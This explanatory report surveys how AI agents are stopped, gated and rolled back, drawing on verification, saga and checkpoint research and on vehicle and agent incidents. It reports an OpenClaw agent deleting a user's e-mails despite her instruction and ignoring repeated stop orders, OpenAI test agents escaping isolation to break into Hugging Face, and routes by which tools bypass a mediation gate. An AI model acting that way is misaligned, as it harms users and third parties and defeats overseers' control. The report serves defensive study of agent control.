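Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules in several ways. He proved the safety properties for a mathematical model of the program and used a model checker to explore about 75 million states, covering up to four runs with three labels each. Another proof covers any number of runs and labels. For the actual program, he checked every order in which two competing threads could act in three small scenarios. He also compared the program's decisions with the model's over 12 million random operations and found no difference.

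The proofs cover the model, and only testing connects the model to the running program. The proofs don't cover the network code, the storage or the system that keeps several copies of SoundGate in agreement. The work uncovered real errors, including one that could release an action twice, but the preprint lists two defects in one place and a different two in another. An independent reader should check the published code before relying on it.

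### Complete mediation in practice

All of these results assume complete mediation. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool runs unchecked, and neither SoundGate nor the operator detects it. Wrapping a tool takes little code, but in a large program, finding every tool that can change something may take much longer. Khan supplies a scanner that looks for unwrapped calls, but it can't detect calls chosen at runtime or calls inside third-party libraries.

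A stronger method is to have the operating system block every route out except SoundGate. Khan did this in two ways under Linux. He put the tools in a closed network that contained only SoundGate, and he had the system reject connections to any other address. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the outside world, instead of bypassing SoundGate unnoticed.

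Network rules don't stop an agent from writing to a shared folder that another program reads and acts on. In a separate test, Khan tried three such routes: a file, a local connection between programs, and shared memory. All three worked without further restrictions, and none worked after he had the operating system block them.

A tool that can connect only to SoundGate can't contact the mail server, even after SoundGate releases an approved e-mail. In a real deployment, a trusted program with network access would have to send the e-mail for the tool. That program would also be a good place to keep the passwords for the mail server and the payment service, so that the agent never has them.

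### Effects that have already left

Some actions continue at another company after they have passed the gate. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside service. Even after the operator has cancelled the task and withdrawn the agent's password, and the agent's process has ended, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

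Zhu and Wang, who are affiliated with universities and a company called Accentrust, propose that every service that can still carry out an action should install a *fence*, a rule that rejects anything arriving later under the withdrawn permission. The operator may not report that the agent's authority has ended until every service has confirmed its fence and accounted for what it accepted earlier. If a reply is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never makes it a success.

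The tests used simulated services. A scheduled action still took effect in two runs that used only cancellation and in one where the operator withdrew permission without a fence. Services with fences rejected the action in two ordinary runs, after a restart, and when an outdated process tried again. The suite is tiny, but its results agree with Khan's. The method also needs the services' cooperation. If a bank offers no way to install a fence or query a pending transfer, no software on the agent's side can supply the missing confirmation.

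### How long a stop order takes

A stop order needs time to travel, much as a driver needs time to react. If an agent carries out $r$ actions a second and the order takes $d$ seconds to arrive, the agent can complete about

$$r\,d$$

further actions. A database migration that moves 20 records a second would move another 100 in five seconds.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measures this delay for a broker, a program that checks an agent's permission before each action. The broker checked with a central service every five seconds for withdrawn permissions. After a withdrawal, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and up to 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. The average is about what one would expect, since a withdrawal at a random moment comes, on average, half an interval before the next check. More frequent checks would shorten the delay.

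The broker also stopped agents when no order could reach it. In 1,000 tests where it lost contact with the central service, it refused every request once its stored information had expired. An operator can therefore limit the delay even if the network fails, provided that agents need fresh permission to continue. However, a network fault will then also stop healthy agents.

A stop order can take much longer on a busy system than on a quiet one. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how long control commands took to reach the sites of a distributed system. In trial runs, 99 per cent of commands arrived within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on which of three sites they were sent to, so the team planned for 400 milliseconds. In the main runs, the time within which 99 per cent arrived rose as high as 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. An agent that needs stopping may well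 be the reason the system is busy, so the delay under load is the one to plan for.

### Stopping agents that have already passed something on

A parent agent may have handed work to sub-agents before anyone stops it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a commentary on a set of risk-management guidelines, warns that killing the parent doesn't recall the sub-agents. One way to reach them is to give all the agents a shared stop signal. In the coding system that *Sema Code* (2026) describes, the main agent and its sub-agents share only this signal, and sub-agents can't create further sub-agents, so there are no deeper levels to search. But a signal inside one program can't reach work that an agent has passed to an outside service.

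Agents can also spread a fault without delegating anything, because other agents read what they write. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. An alert identified the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and by then the assistant had typically sent seven faulty commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, controlled two other devices.

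| Response to the alert | Further faulty lamp commands | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the flagged agent's future connections | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the flagged agent's team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock's quarantine | 0 | 10 |

Airlock records what each agent has read, then freezes every agent that the faulty schedule has influenced. Rejecting the schedule was useless by this point because the assistant had already read it. Emptying the queue of pending commands would also have achieved little, because across the tests agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions when the alert came. The other 75 came from work that hadn't started yet.

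For this late alert, stopping the whole team worked as well as Airlock and is much simpler. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule prevented all the faulty commands and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, while Airlock kept nine. Airlock is more useful when nobody knows how far a fault has spread or which agents belong together. Even then, it needs an alert that identifies the source or at least a symptom.

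None of these experiments measures how long a stop order takes to reach every copy and sub-agent in a large commercial system. The closest is Zhan and colleagues' experiment, which used three sites.

### Shutdown products

Several companies sell products that they say can stop an agent quickly. *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* (Cybernews) reports the security company's claim that its AI Kill Switch can end a misbehaving agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design, which monitors agents from outside the computer they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. TechTarget also lists products from Covasant, ServiceNow and Zenity that can withdraw an agent's permissions when they detect a violation.

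These are product descriptions, not experimental results. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the harder problem is knowing in time which agent to stop.

TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure response time and check that the agent's passwords no longer work. In a good drill, the tester would have the agent start a slow action, such as sending an invoice, and press the shutdown switch before it finishes. The tester should then check the mail server for the invoice instead of trusting the agent's screen.

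## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

The operator of a software agent may often be able to restore an earlier safe state, because an exact copy of a file or database record works as well as the original. A car that has entered a bend too fast cannot go back to where it was two seconds earlier, so its fallback has to lead to a new safe state.

Restoring a backup replaces only what the operator controls, so in the half-finished migration it would not remove the e-mails from customers' inboxes. Last night's backups would bring back all 10,000 customer records but erase every order placed since then.

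### Three ways to undo

*Restoring a saved copy*, or checkpoint, overwrites the present state with an earlier one. *Holding changes back* means that the agent works on a private copy and its outgoing messages wait in a queue until a person or program approves them. Discarding the copy and the queue undoes the work. The "undo send" button in an e-mail program works this way, because the program waits a few seconds before sending. *Compensating* an action means taking another action that counteracts it, such as refunding a payment.

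The right technique depends on the action.

| Class | Example | What remains after the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Adding three servers to a website | Nothing, once someone removes them |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room | A cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Sending a confirmation e-mail | Everything the recipient has read |

The server example comes from *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing online services, and the other two come from *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026). *Rebooting Microreboot* blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorises them separately, and warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Removing half of a shop's servers is easy to undo, but customers can't order anything in the meantime.

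### The migration as a saga

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, a saga divides the work into smaller transactions $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and gives each one a compensating action $C_i$. If step $j+1$ fails, the system carries out

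$$T_1,\dots,T_j,\;C_j,\dots,C_1 .$$

According to *Accompanist* (2026), either every step should eventually succeed or the system should roll all of them back. The migration has three steps for each record.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Copy the record to the new database | Delete the copy |
| Delete the original | Write the original back from the log |
| E-mail the customer the new link | Send a second e-mail withdrawing the link |

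The log has to contain the original record, because copying the record back from the new database would also copy the garbled address. The last compensation is only partial, since the customer may already have used the link.

Suppose the agent has stopped halfway through record 6,000, as before. A recovery program then reads the log backwards:

1. It deletes the copy of record 6,000. The original is still in the old database.
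2. For record 5,999, it sends the correction, writes the original back and deletes the copy. Because it works in reverse order, the record is always in at least one database.
3. It does the same for record 5,998 and so on, down to record 1.

The recovery program undoes 20 records a second, so undoing 6,000 records takes five minutes. If the agent had stopped to have its work checked after every 100 records, the program would have had to undo at most 100, which takes five seconds.

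The log must also show the actual order of the steps. The system in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) ensures this by waiting for each outside call to finish before starting the next, so the calls in a saga can't run in parallel.

#### When the undo fails

Suppose the recovery program writes record 3,500 back and crashes before logging the write. After a restart, the log doesn't show whether the write happened. The program can safely repeat the command if it was "set record 3,500 to these values", but repeating "add a customer with these values" would create a second customer. Compensations therefore need to be *idempotent*, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. Sending the correcting e-mail isn't idempotent, so some customers may receive it twice.

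Repeating a failed compensation doesn't help if the old database has run out of space. Records 1 to 3,500 are then stuck in the new database, and the rest are in the old one. A saga has no further step for undoing the change when a compensation fails. Perera and colleagues' system stops and reports the error, and Mohammadi and colleagues' system marks the outcome "unresolved" for an operator to deal with. The website can keep running in this state only if it searches both databases, and even then it shows the garbled addresses.

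#### When someone has used the new data

Suppose customer 2,000 followed the link and changed her phone number before the undo began. If the recovery program writes back the original record from the log, it erases her new number. The program can avoid this by comparing each field with the value the agent wrote. Her address still matches the agent's garbled version, so the program restores the original. Her phone number doesn't match, so somebody else must have changed it, and the program keeps the new one.

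But a warehouse worker may already have posted a parcel to the garbled address, and no change to the database will bring it back. This can happen because sagas let other people and programs see unfinished work. The operator could lock each record until the saga ends, but customers couldn't change their details in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

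### Undoing cloud repairs

Some companies want agents to repair failing online services, but a bad repair can turn a partial outage into a complete one. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore built an agent system that undoes repairs that make matters worse.

Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the severity of the failure,

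$$\mu=w_1A+w_2V+w_3L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_i$ are positive. If the severity has risen or the service has crashed, STRATUS restores the recorded state. In one of their examples, installing a faulty version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

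Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity between attempts never exceeds its starting level. This is weaker than the safe-stop invariant, which also rules out harm during the undo. The service's users still experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes.

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore allows an action only if it has a matching undo. It makes some destructive actions reversible, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Many other actions are easy to reverse because cloud platforms such as Kubernetes work from a description of the desired state, so the undo can restore the old description. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for an application's data and its interactions with outside services.

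They tested three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Retrying with undo also took a third less time than retrying without it. However, the test covered only 13 problems and measured successful repairs rather than successful undos.

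On a second benchmark, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 failures, averaging almost 29 minutes per problem. In eight problems, it cleared the simulated faults by restarting the affected programs, but a real misconfiguration would usually survive a restart. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably need the undo less often.

### Holding changes back until the end

The idea of undoing an agent's actions predates STRATUS. Shishir Patil and colleagues argued for it in 2024 in *GoEX*, a proposed runtime for language-model applications. Several groups have since built systems that treat an agent's whole task as a transaction.

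In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a shadow copy of its files while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the combined result and either releases or discards it. It determines what it can hold back from a description of what each tool reads, changes and sends. It either blocks a tool without a description or records that the tool has acted outside its control.

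The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hazard, such as a clean-up command that deletes too many files. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. But they built the workflows around five types of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence about other risks.

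In a separate test, they had an agent take a wrong step, rolled it back and checked whether the work could resume. The work could resume in all 15 trials, and the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Discarding a shadow copy is quick, but making one can be slow because Cordon copies the working directory before it runs a command, and the delay grows with the size of the project.

Holding changes back doesn't suit every task. If an agent's next step depends on a reply to an e-mail waiting in an outbox, someone has to release the e-mail before the rest of the task is complete.

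### Combining the techniques

Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, carries out reversible and compensable actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions until the whole task is ready to commit. In the travel example, the agent books the hotel at once, but Atomix holds the confirmation e-mail until every booking has succeeded. A developer writes about 17 lines of code for each tool to specify its class and, where possible, how to compensate for its actions.

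To test the classification, they ran 500 trials in which a task was about to fail and its e-mail should not have gone out.

| Method | Wrong e-mails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 of 500 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the step | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

In 500 further trials where sending was correct, all the methods delivered every e-mail. Two older methods also sent no wrong e-mails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of special code for the tool. The last row matters most for a safe stop, because a single wrong label let most of the wrong e-mails go out.

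They also ran simulated shop-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, far more than one would expect in normal use. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, restoring checkpoints completed 16, and each of the other methods completed at most two. The main advantage of Atomix over checkpoints is therefore that it prevents irreversible mistakes. Its own processing adds only microseconds to each call.

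Atomix can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it releases a bank transfer but the e-mail that should follow fails, the money has already gone. *Janus* (2026), which presents a competing system, also notes that these systems have had little crash testing. The Atomix tests simulated crashes only inside one process, and the Cordon tests checked only whether work could resume after a rollback.

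### Finding the right compensation

A recovery program needs to know which action undoes another, for example that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight". RAC, Perera and colleagues' system, looks for this first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's description. If it finds nothing, it queries a language model. If that also fails, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it is dangerous because no action can undo an irreversible one, so RAC may treat irreversible actions as harmless.

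RAC logs each call and, after a failure that it can't fix by retrying or using another tool, runs compensating actions for the completed calls in reverse order. On simulated airline-service tasks, it raised the success rate of an ordinary LangGraph agent from 82 to 97 per cent and cut the average time from 52 to 50 seconds. On telecom tasks, the success rate rose from 45 to 99 per cent, but the average time rose from 16 to 58 seconds. Declining a task also counted as a success if the agent left no side effects.

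A harder test asked the agent to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and took 74 seconds on average, while the ordinary agent failed all three. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but even a simple rollback was not reliable.

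Recovery can also go on for too long. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a system that makes a new plan when the old one fails. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code first. In one scheduling test without time or token limits, SagaLLM made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

### Restoring withdrawn permissions

A checkpoint of an agent may include its permissions as well as its work. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint while an agent has permission to issue refunds. An operator then notices suspicious refunds and withdraws the permission. If the agent later crashes and the system restores the checkpoint, the agent can issue refunds again unless the system checks which permissions are still valid. Similarly, if the agent used a permission for a single payment after the checkpoint, the restored copy still lists that permission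 as unused. The restored agent may also have no record of the payment and repeat it, as some frameworks did in Khan's tests.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that prevents this. When it starts an agent from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions $P_{\text{saved}}$ with the current ones $P_{\text{now}}$ and with the limits of the task $M$, and grants at most

$$P_{\text{saved}}\cap P_{\text{now}}\cap M .$$

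In the example, the refund permission is in the first set but no longer in the second, so the agent doesn't get it back. The runtime also drops expired permissions and those with a limited number of uses. It keeps the record of outside effects instead of rewinding it, so the history still shows any refunds the agent issued after 10:00.

Zhang reports no unauthorised effects among 119 in tests of the whole runtime, but this figure doesn't measure the restoration rule's effect separately. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any rollback. None of them measured how well a system undoes the effects of its tools after the agent's permission has lapsed.

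That case matters because compensating actions, such as cancelling a hotel room booked by mistake, also need permission. This is another reason to run the recovery program under its own identity, with permission to take only those actions.

### Effects that rollback cannot reach

Let $x$ be the state of everything the operator can restore, and $y$ the state of everything else. Suppose the two were $(x_0,y_0)$ at the checkpoint and are $(x_1,y_1)$ now. A perfect rollback produces

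$$(x_0,y_1),$$

which is not the earlier state $(x_0,y_0)$. Nobody may ever have checked this combination. For example, a shop that restores its database after taking an order may have a customer who has paid and no record of what she bought.

Information that has reached someone outside is part of $y$. Deleting the sender's copy doesn't stop the recipient from using it or passing it on. A payment to an outsider is also part of $y$, because the money now belongs to someone else. Getting it back requires the cooperation of the recipient, a bank or a court, and the recipient may have spent it. A message can have further effects once someone reads it. If an agent wrongly tells a traveller that her flight is cancelled and she gives up her seat, a correction an hour later won't restore it.

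The same tool can produce effects of different classes. If an agent leaks a password, the operator can make the leak worthless by changing the password before anyone uses it, but there is no such remedy for a leaked medical diagnosis. A refund can compensate for a purchase from a reputable shop, but a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. A single label for "send e-mail" or "make payment" will therefore be wrong for some calls, unless the designer treats every call as irreversible and accepts the delays. Holding an action back gives a checker more time and context, but it doesn't prevent the loss if the checker approves the wrong payment.

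## Records from deployment: stops that failed, harmed or worked

Deployed systems encounter conditions that nobody thought to include in proofs or laboratory tests. Six cases, four involving vehicles and two involving software agents, are documented well enough to compare.

| Case | Trigger | Who or what ordered the stop | Time | Resulting state | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
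| Cruise car, October 2023 | Collision with a pedestrian | The car's software | 8.8 seconds | At rest on the pedestrian's leg | The software identifies a crash correctly |
| Waymo cars, December 2025 | Traffic lights without power | Each car's software, later the company | Two minutes or more per stoppage, hours for the fleet | Cars in junctions, later parked | Remote staff can answer in time |
| Baidu cars, March 2026 | Unexplained malfunction | Unknown | Up to 90 minutes for passengers | Cars in traffic lanes | Cars fail one at a time |
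| F-16 fighters, since 2014 | Predicted crash into the ground | The aircraft's software | Seconds | Wings level and climbing | None in the credited cases |
| OpenClaw agent, February 2026 | Unwanted deletion of e-mails | The user | More than two minutes | Process killed | The agent obeys messages |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Detection of an intrusion | The victim's security team | Up to three days | Access cut off, source still unknown | Isolation holds, and alerts lead to action |

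### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used an investigation that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time from impact | Event |
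|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over and drags her along |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
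| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a tyre on at least one of her legs |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The pullover was the car's fallback, meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. With a person under the car, any movement was harmful, and the stop at 1.78 seconds was already the best state available, though pulling over might have been reasonable after a side impact. The software broke the safe-stop invariant by starting a fallback without knowing whether it would do harm.

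Cruise's investigators identified no hardware or software failure, though an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. An analysis limited to broken components would therefore have missed the danger. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff before it moves again. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short. He suspects the designers wanted cars to clear the road quickly because Cruise cars had earlier drawn heavy criticism for stopping in traffic.

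### Waymo cars waiting for an answer

Waiting for remote staff works only if they can keep up. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo was operating about 1,000 robotaxis there and that cellular networks also failed.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog developed and some waited in the road for an answer.

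Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 20 workers each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. Few cars wait long if 1,000 requests arrive each hour, but if the rate rises to 1,800, the queue grows by 600 an hour. A car that sends a request at the end of the first hour then waits half an hour in the junction.

Waymo told the state regulator that its robotaxis stopped 1,593 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stoppages, because Waymo didn't have that many cars in the city. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least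 63 cases. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at a substation.

The cars also obstructed each other. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo then ordered a second kind of stop, suspending its service at 6 pm and telling the cars to pull over and park. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 8:24 pm the chief executive told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was on its way back to base. Clearing the fleet therefore took at most about two and a half hours from the suspension.

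The first stop can be judged against the second. The outage had not damaged the cars' sensors, brakes or steering, and most of the cars could evidently park when told to. A parked car was therefore the expected condition, as distinct from an attainable one, and a car that stopped in a junction had failed to reach it.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue for human checks by removing some of them, while Koopman wants to add a check after every collision. The two recommendations are compatible, because a car that has just hit someone should stay where it is, and a car approaching an unlit junction can ask before it enters. A car should ask for help only where it can safely wait for the answer. If it must ask elsewhere, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend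 on an answer.

The public record is incomplete. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony that Waymo kept one member of the city's emergency staff on hold for nearly an hour.

### Mass stoppages in 2026

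On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but none did.

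*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside the stopped cars and that some couldn't open the doors. The report comes from a website that collects curiosities, so the exact duration is uncertain.

Neither the police statement nor the early reports established what made the cars stop. But 100 cars are very unlikely to develop separate faults on the same evening, so they probably depended on something shared, such as a server, a network or a software update. A proof about one car doesn't cover this situation. Even if every car had a verified path to the hard shoulder, the shoulder might not have room for all of them at once.

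A stopped car, like a hovering drone, can run out of power. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some Waymo cars idled in Fourth of July traffic until their batteries were empty and blocked traffic for hours. A car with a dead battery can't move aside when a gap opens and needs a tow truck.

An operator can reduce the problem by taking cars off the road before trouble starts. When heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it suspended service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* still identifies one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the flooding disabled. That is far fewer than in the blackout, but the two events differ too much to credit the preparation with the whole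 improvement.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The clearest success is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a tight turn or be concentrating on something else. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description of the system by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

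The design resembles a Simplex architecture with the pilot as the nominal controller. The software predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The pilot can override it.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees and needs one second to roll level. It loses 100 metres during the roll. Of the 5 g, about 1 g offsets the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards. The height it loses during the pull is then roughly

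$$\frac{v^2}{4g}\,(1-\cos 30^\circ)=\frac{200^2}{39.2}\times 0.134\approx 137\text{ metres}.$$

The software therefore has to act at least 240 metres above level ground. In a 60-degree dive it would need about 680 metres. Acting earlier would be safer, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and needless pull-ups would tempt them to switch the system off. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter squadrons, has a rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

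Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither organisation dates its count, so the lower one may be older.

There is good evidence that the system has saved pilots in individual cases. In one, a recording from an F-16's display shows the student pilot losing consciousness and the aircraft heading for the ground before the system levelled its wings. The pilot came round during the recovery and pulled up harder. Without the system, the aircraft would very likely have crashed.

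There is much less evidence about failures. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force had only just begun to install the system.

In December 2020, another pilot died in a night crash in Michigan after the aircraft's GPS had degraded, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. Auto GCAS relies on accurate navigation, so such a fault could in principle give it wrong data or disable it. However, this crash should not be counted as an Auto GCAS failure without evidence that the aircraft had a working system at the time.

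The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes. Checking that figure would require the number of aircraft that crashed with the system working, but Lockheed Martin's account includes neither that number nor a count of needless pull-ups.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a robotaxi because the ground doesn't move, the map exists before take-off, and the sky above is usually empty, so the same manoeuvre nearly always works. The Cruise car had none of these advantages, since it had to choose a manoeuvre while a person was somewhere underneath it.

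### An agent that ignored "stop"

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as e-mail. In February 2026, Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act without her permission, but it began deleting e-mails anyway.

Yue explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent program shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Her instruction disappeared in the process. The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands.

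Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which she said that the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer. The agent therefore stopped more than two minutes after her first order.

It is unclear how many e-mails Yue lost. She wrote that the agent was deleting them, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. If the mail service kept deleted messages in a recoverable folder, she could have restored them.

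The approval rule and the order to stop both failed because they existed only as text for the language model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced them. A gate would have held each deletion until Yue approved it, even after the agent had lost its copy of the instruction. A stop button connected to the gate would also have worked from her phone. The evidence is one user's account and screenshots, but they are enough to show that a typed "stop" can fail.

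### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press accounts of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* covers the May sighting, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the June alert.

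| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the test continues |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, whose security team detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
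| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face took at most three days to contain the attack. OpenAI needed about nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it couldn't end the agents' processes because it didn't know where they were running. The agents also gained access to a customer of Modal Labs and to a user's account at another service. Blocking them at one victim didn't protect the others. Only OpenAI could halt all the agents at once, but it first had to realise that they were its own.

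OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, and a day would have been enough time to end a test. But OpenAI assessed its own monitor on an incident it already understood. The claim also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in an ordinary week.

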